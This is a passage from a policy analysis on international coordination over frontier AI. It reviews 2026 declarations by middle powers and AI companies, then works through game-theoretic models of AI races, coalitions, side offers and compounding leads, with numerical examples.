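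The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Neither did South Korea or Taiwan, so the Netherlands was the only signatory among the four main chip-supplying countries. The 20 countries that signed have about 15 percent of world GDP and 6 percent of world population. Adding the rest of the EU would raise those shares to 25 and 9 percent, but the Commission cannot make such a commitment for those countries on its own. Even if every signatory had wanted the treaty, they would have needed India or a group of other populous countries to activate it.

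The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the call, but it creates no legal obligations, sets no capability thresholds and establishes no agency (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also demands testing only before release. That would not cover a model that a laboratory used only for its own research, which is the kind Amadori and his co-authors fear most.

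Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). That agency inspects nuclear sites in countries that have accepted inspections. It began in 1957 with the support of both superpowers, but the new institution would start without that support.

Matthias Spielkamp, head of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, complained that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argued that existing European law and laws against hacking could stop reckless behaviour if governments threatened executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Leicht expects the opposite, because an AI company that finds European rules too burdensome can ask Washington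 to intervene.

The signatories could do more at home without anyone's permission. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were legally binding. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions in the study required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Common testing rules would give a coalition some practice in inspecting models before it tried to enforce a ban, though they would not stop superintelligence.

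### From the call to Paris

A remote meeting on AI risks held by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November produced a second declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere, according to NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026).

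The companies promised to allow some independent testing, warn early of problems and shut down their systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Their participation is an improvement on September, because two of them build some of the most capable models. But Google and Meta did not sign, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or penalties in the French government's announcement.

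The declaration also had fewer states behind it. Only five of the 20 countries from September were among its first signatories, and with France they have about 7 percent of world GDP and 2 percent of the world's population. The British and Japanese prime ministers and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, according to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, but their governments were not among the first signatories either. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer cooperation on assessing risks but stressed that states could choose different ways of monitoring models.

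Three days later, Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026). The ministers committed only to exploring cooperation, such as having their AI institutes share methods for testing models and developing military AI together. The statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

In October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) described the September call as "just a call to action", but said it might show that middle powers were building the networks they needed to coordinate. It argued that Britain should lead this effort. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to seek a global agreement and plans to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus, so any agreement there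 would restrain them only as far as they agreed to.

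## Formal models of when followers gain by joining forces

A government that joins a treaty or a shared laboratory has to guess how the leader and the other followers will respond. Game theorists model these guesses by specifying what each player can do and how much it values each outcome. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Most models of technology races have only two players, so they don't cover coalitions directly. But a coalition would change things that the models do include, such as the number of racers, the distance between them and the reward for coming first.

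### A race in which teams cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assumed in *Racing to the Precipice* that the first AI would transform the world, and modelled several teams racing to build it. Each team has some skill and chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's care is also the chance that its AI is safe, so a care of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, so when *e* is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

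If everyone knows everyone's skill, the danger depends on the gap *g* between the two most skilled teams. Let the leader's care be *s*. The follower can win only by cutting its own care to just below *s* − *g*, and that is also what its victory would be worth. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the follower to overtake it:

(1 − *e*)*s* = *s* − *g*, so *s* = *g*/*e* (or 1, if *g* is larger than *e*)

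With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's care is 0.5, and there is an even chance of disaster.

Pooling by followers can make this race more dangerous. If the leader's skill is 1.0 and two followers have 0.7 and 0.6, the gap between the leader and its nearest rival is 0.3. If the followers merge and reach 0.9, the gap falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 83 percent. The merger would make the race safer only if the merged team overtook the leader and reached more than 1.3. Lowering enmity reduces the danger more reliably. If enmity fell from 0.6 to 0.3 in the original race, the leader could take full care.

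The table shows the chance of disaster under these rules when each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill, even their own (%) | Everybody knows every team's skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 1 | 50 | 67 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60 | 67 |
| 5 | 1 | 80 | 83 |

More teams make the race more dangerous because someone is more likely to be close behind the leader. The spread in skill between teams also affects the danger. If skill varied twice as widely, two teams that knew nothing would take full care even at the highest enmity.

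*Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that teams can become less careful when they know more about their rivals' progress. A leader that sees a rival just behind knows it will lose unless it cuts corners, whereas a team that doesn't know where its rivals stand only slightly improves its chance of winning by taking a little less care.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, finds that information can make a race safer or more dangerous. States may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and take more risks. Followers that pool their intelligence about the leader therefore can't assume that knowing more will make everyone safer.

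### Followers that give up and followers that gamble

In a patent race, companies pay for research and only the first to finish gets the patent. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), cites earlier models in which a large gap discourages the company that is behind.

For example, suppose the leader needs one more discovery, the follower needs three, and each is equally likely to make the next one. The follower wins only if it makes the next three in a row, which has a one-in-eight chance. If the patent is worth 60 and staying in the race costs 10, the follower's expected winnings are only 7.5, so it gives up. If it needed only two discoveries, its expected winnings would be 15 and it would stay in.

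If a second follower also needs three discoveries and the two share everything they find, they are together twice as likely as the leader to make the next discovery, and their chance of making three in a row is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. The patent's expected value to the pair is then about 17.8. Each gets half of that, 8.9, which is still less than the 10 each must pay. But safety from a dominant leader, unlike the patent, does not have to be split. If success is worth 60 to each follower, each can expect 17.8 for a cost of 10, so pooling can make sense for defence even when it would lose money in business.

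A follower that is too close to give up may do something reckless. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models two states that each want to be first to use a risky technology, such as a new autonomous weapon. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and some chance of learning more each period. It can use the technology now or wait. A more powerful version is more likely to win, but a state that uses the most powerful version it can build is more likely to cause a disaster for both. At the highest level of knowledge, the technology is safe and always works. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* again measures enmity.

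Take a follower that is sure to lose unless it acts now. If it acts, it has an 11 percent chance of causing a disaster, a 39 percent chance of winning and a 50 percent chance of failing harmlessly and then losing. With an enmity of 0.6:

Value of waiting = −0.6

Value of acting = −0.11 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.41

It acts. If enmity were only 0.2, acting would be worth −0.21 and waiting −0.20, so it would wait.

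Stafford and colleagues find that if enmity is high and the follower's inferior technology works fairly well, the race becomes safer when the follower catches up, because it can then compete without taking such large risks. If enmity is low or the technology works poorly, the race is safer while the follower stays behind. The results are similar with three states. If enmity is low or the followers' technology works poorly, the race is safest with one leader and two followers. If enmity is high and the technology works well, it is safest when all three are level. In between, it can be safest for one follower to draw level while the other stays behind.

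They ask whether middle powers should help a frustrated follower catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower stops trying. Either might work in their model, but they warn against treating this result as general advice and think it may be better to reduce the enmity.

Sharing safety research can also backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states at first hold back their most powerful version if using it carries more than about a 20 percent risk of disaster. If researchers reduce the risk to just under 17 percent, both states use it immediately, and the overall danger rises. That danger then falls only if researchers reduce the risk further.

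### Partners that also compete with each other

Followers often compete with one another as well as with the leader. In 1988 the economists Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published a model of two firms that sell the same product and can plan their research jointly. If a firm does *x* units of research, its own production cost falls by *x* and its rival's falls by *βx*, where the spillover *β* is the share of the knowledge that leaks, from 0 to 1. Each extra unit of research costs more than the last. The firms choose how much research to do and then how much to sell.

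A firm's research affects its rival in two ways. The leak helps the rival, but the rival also faces a stronger competitor. With the simple demand curve in the model, a firm's sales rise or fall in proportion to:

(2 − *β*) × its own research + (2*β* − 1) × its rival's research

The last term is positive only if *β* is above one half. In that case, firms that plan separately do less research than would be best for them jointly, because each ignores how its research helps the other, and planning together leads them to do more. When *β* is below one half, joint planning reduces research, since each firm's research mostly takes customers from its partner.

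The table gives the results for one set of numbers. The most any customer would pay is 10 above the original production cost, each extra unit sold lowers the price by 1, and research costs *x*².

| Spillover (*β*) | How the firms plan research | Research by each | Total fall in each firm's cost | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Separately | 2.6 | 3.2 | 12.3 |
| 0.2 | Together | 1.6 | 1.9 | 13.2 |
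| 0.8 | Separately | 1.8 | 3.2 | 16.2 |
| 0.8 | Together | 3.1 | 5.6 | 17.4 |
| 1 | Together, sharing everything | 4.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |

Planning together raises the partners' profits at every level of spillover, even when they do less research. Partners may therefore be happy with a joint programme that is leaving them further behind the leader. Followers that want to catch up need to share their results as well as agree on budgets. Spillover was probably low in ELDO, because its members limited what their partners learned.

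The model has no leader, and knowledge leaks only between the partners. If the leader learns as much from a joint programme as the members do, the members may not catch up. But partners that do not compete for customers or territory lose little when the other grows stronger, so sharing suits them better than the firms in the model.

### How a leader can keep a follower out

A leader may prefer to compensate a follower for no longer competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another GovAI draft, examines a deal in which the leader does this by sharing knowledge. In the model, two states can fund AI research in each period, and each discovery is useful in itself. At some unknown point, a discovery produces transformative AI, which brings a lasting benefit to the state that makes it and a lasting loss to the other. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states.

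Under the deal, the follower does no research. Each time the leader discovers something, it hands over one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI, for itself. If either side cheats, both sides return to racing permanently. The follower gets useful technology, and the leader gets a safer race that it is sure to win.

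Whether the deal holds depends on how far behind the follower is. In one of the draft's examples, it holds only when the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. A follower three or more behind would accept the deal, but the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears only when coming second brings a large loss. When they reduce that loss from 4 to 1, the follower would accept the deal however far behind it is, but the leader would always rather keep its discoveries.

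Pooling their discoveries could bring followers close enough to the leader that it will bargain with them. Two followers that are each four discoveries behind have nothing to bargain with, but together they might be only two behind. The coalition would then benefit its members even if it never caught up. Britain likewise got American weapon designs only after it had built its own bomb, although Sputnik also made the United States more willing to share them.

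The leader could instead make a side offer of old technology to one member of the coalition. Cash is often less convincing, because the gap keeps growing while the leader pays. If the follower will be too far behind to threaten anyone after five years, the leader will stop paying then, so the follower should resume racing in year four. Foreseeing this, the leader has no reason to pay in year three, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier payment. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the follower close enough to resume the race. The problem is worst when discoveries come quickly. When they are rare, cash can work too, sometimes even where sharing technology does not.

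Stafford and Trager also test whether the deal holds when one side can cheat undetected. If the follower can do research in secret, the deal still holds in some cases, such as when transformative AI is far off or accidents would do great damage. If the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand over one discovery at fixed intervals, though a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to hand over, which would end the deal.

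Their real-world example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology. States without nuclear weapons objected that they got nothing in return. These states included several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be capable of building a bomb within ten years. The final 1968 text promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. But some studies find that states receiving such help are more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and one historian doubts that the United States saw the treaty as a trade.

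The model probably overstates how easily a follower could start racing again. A state that has done no research for ten years may have the leader's old designs but few people who know how to improve on them.

### When two countries can agree to go slowly

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, ask when two equal countries would both choose to develop AGI carefully. They note that the model of Armstrong and colleagues leaves out what drives countries to invest. In their own model, each country chooses careful or fast development without knowing the other's choice. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing a fast one has a smaller chance, *x*. If either goes fast, both lose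 *c*, which represents the added danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

The table sets *A* at 100, *B* at 40 and *x* at 20 percent, and compares two values of *c*.

| This country | The other country | Value to this country if *c* is 10 | Value to this country if *c* is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 70 | 70 |
| Fast | Careful | 78 | 58 |
| Careful | Fast | 42 | 22 |
| Fast | Fast | 60 | 40 |

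When the cost is 10, going fast is better whatever the other country does. Both go fast and get 60, although both could have had 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When the cost is 30, a country does best by copying the other. If both are careful, neither wants to change, but the same is true if both are fast. They then need to trust each other, and being able to check on each other would help. In general, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if:

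(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Here the left side is 0.3 × 60, or 18.

Followers could change this result by raising *B*, the value of coming second. If a pooled laboratory could reproduce the leader's AI soon afterwards, second place might be worth 80 instead of 40. The left side would fall to 6, and even with a cost of 10 both countries could safely choose to be careful. Pooling looks more promising here than in *Racing to the Precipice*, because a second-placed team in that earlier model gains nothing from having built a good AI of its own.

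Abraham and colleagues also let the race run for several rounds, with a probability *p* that nobody builds AGI in a given round. Each such round pays a country something for its progress. Keeping to careful development is then stable if it pays more per round than going fast alone, by at least:

((1 − *p*)/*p*) × ((0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*)

With the original numbers and a cost of 10, careful development has to yield about 0.9 more per round if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and 8 more if the chance is 50 percent. Restraint is therefore harder to agree on when AGI seems close.

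The model is less useful for followers because it is symmetric, and a country well behind does not have an even chance of winning. It also leaves out sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, models a race between the United States and China that includes it. In the model, each country sabotages the other, though both would grow fastest by cooperating. Large enough shared dangers could still give them a reason to cooperate.

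### Leads that grow by themselves

Followers have less need to hurry if the leader's advantage will shrink anyway. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models a leading and a following economy to find out when that advantage shrinks. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower's policies can no longer restore the balance. He assumes that AI can replace all human labour and works reliably.

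The model tracks the gaps between the leader and the follower in AI quality, in how widely each economy uses AI, and in the hardware available to run it. On its own, each gap may shrink as the follower copies the leader. But developers learn how to improve their AI as it is used more widely, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

If hardware is plentiful and the gaps in quality and use each shrink when left alone, the lead grows only if the product of the two boosts exceeds the product of the two rates of shrinkage. In one of Sytsma's scenarios, both boosts are 0.9 and both gaps shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year. The product of the boosts is 0.81, far more than the 0.04 for the rates, so the lead grows even though the AI does not improve itself. In a scenario that is more pessimistic about AI progress, the boosts are 0.05 and 0.1 and both rates are 0.25.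 The lead disappears because the product of the boosts is only 0.005, compared with 0.0625 for the rates.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In about a fifth, the conditions favoured convergence. These shares depend on the range of assumptions he chose, so they are not forecasts. For example, in about five-eighths of his range for technology, better AI directly speeds up its own improvement. That feedback was present in 96 percent of the simulations that reached the hundredfold gap.

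He then tested two packages of measures that a follower could use once the leader's income was five times its own. One restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows the growth of its data centres. The other keeps the leader's AI out of allied and third-country markets.

| Policy | Strength | Hundredfold gap avoided if AI speeds up its own progress (%) | Hundredfold gap avoided if it does not (%) |
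|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict chips and data centres | Medium | 6 | 68 |
| Restrict chips and data centres | Strong | 12 | 93 |
| Keep the leader's AI out of other markets | Medium | 1 | 15 |
| Keep the leader's AI out of other markets | Strong | 1 | 19 |

Acting earlier helps most where AI speeds up its own progress. Strong restrictions then avoid the hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time.

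Both policies would usually need several countries, because a leader refused by one supplier or shut out of one market can turn to another. The simulations show what such a coalition might achieve, but they leave out any losses the follower would suffer by acting and any retaliation by the leader. Sytsma also leaves out how alliances form.

In this model, pooling research may only delay the gap's growth. If the gap doubles every three years, followers that halve it will face the original gap again three years later. To stop it from growing, they have to weaken the feedback, for instance by copying the leader faster or limiting its hardware.

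### Two followers and a side offer

The next example uses invented numbers to combine the drawbacks of pooling. Parity with the leader is worth 100 to a follower, and doing nothing is worth 0. A weak follower that tries alone spends 20 for a 10 percent chance of success. If two weak followers pool their work, each spends 10 on research and 5 on coordination, such as negotiating and running a joint organisation. Their chance of success rises to 35 percent, but success is worth only 90 to each because they must share control.

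| Follower | Chance of success (%) | Value of success | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, alone | 10 | 100 | 20 | −10 |
| Weak, pooled | 35 | 90 | 15 | 16.5 |
| Strong, alone | 50 | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Strong, pooled | 60 | 70 | 15 | 27 |

The weak followers should pool. Coordination could cost each of them up to 21.5 before the project stopped being worthwhile.

A side offer worth more than 16.5 to either follower breaks the pact. The leader needs to pay only one of them, because the other would lose 10 by carrying on alone and so would also quit. If the pact's success would cost the leader 60, a 35 percent chance of it costs 21 on average, so the leader gains by offering 17. A follower that has already paid its 15 would give up an expected 31.5 by leaving, so only an offer above that would tempt it, which is why Leicht wanted members to pay early.

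Free riding becomes a problem when a third follower appears. If it joined on the same terms, everyone's chance of success would rise to 42 percent, and it would gain 0.42 × 90 − 15 = 22.8. If the other two would share a success with it anyway, it could stay out, contribute nothing and expect 31.5. The members could bring it in by refusing to share with outsiders, which would reduce the value of staying out to zero. Or they could pay it a little over 8.7 to join, which would still leave them better off because its membership is worth 6.3 to each of them, or 12.6 in total.

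A spare member also makes the project harder to break up with side offers, because the project can survive the loss of one partner and the leader has to win over two. But a member that knows the others can manage without it has more reason to free ride.

The strong follower has a 50 percent chance of success alone, and pooling raises that only to 60 percent. If it also has to give up so much control that success is worth 70 instead of 100, it gains 27 from pooling and 30 from working alone, so it stays out. De Gaulle made a similar choice in 1958, when France could finish its first bomb without its partners. The result depends mostly on how much control the strong follower has to give up, and it would join if success in the pool were worth more than 75.

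A weaker partner could also offer to pay more. If the strong follower paid 11 and its partner 19, the strong follower would gain 31 from pooling and the partner would still gain 23, which is much better than nothing. The Ariane partners made the opposite trade, with France paying more and getting control.

### What the models leave out

All these models treat a state or firm as a single decision-maker with settled aims. In practice, the minister who signs an agreement may be out of office before it produces anything, and voters may care more about jobs than about parity with a leader. A legislature can undo a government's promises, as Congress did when it ended atomic sharing with Britain in 1946. A model of a side offer would also have to include who benefits from it. An offer worth 10 to a country might be worth 50 to the region that gets the new data centre, and that region may decide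 an election.

Most of the models also assume that players know their own and their rivals' positions. Stafford and Trager allow for some secrecy, but only between two players. In a coalition, members can hide their best work from each other, and each new member gives the leader another place to spy. Followers may also misjudge their own chances. In the invented example, a weak follower that wrongly believed it had a 40 percent chance of succeeding alone would expect to gain 20, refuse to pool and probably fail.

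Finally, the models do not fully cover cases with several leaders. Two leaders might bid against each other for the same follower, which would raise the price of breaking a coalition, as Kazakhstan's deals with both superpowers suggest. One leader might also fund a coalition to hold back the other. The models also give different predictions for evenly matched leaders. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two leaders of equal and known skill take no safety precautions, and disaster is certain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, two evenly matched rivals may both wait until the technology is safer, because each still has a fair chance of winning later.
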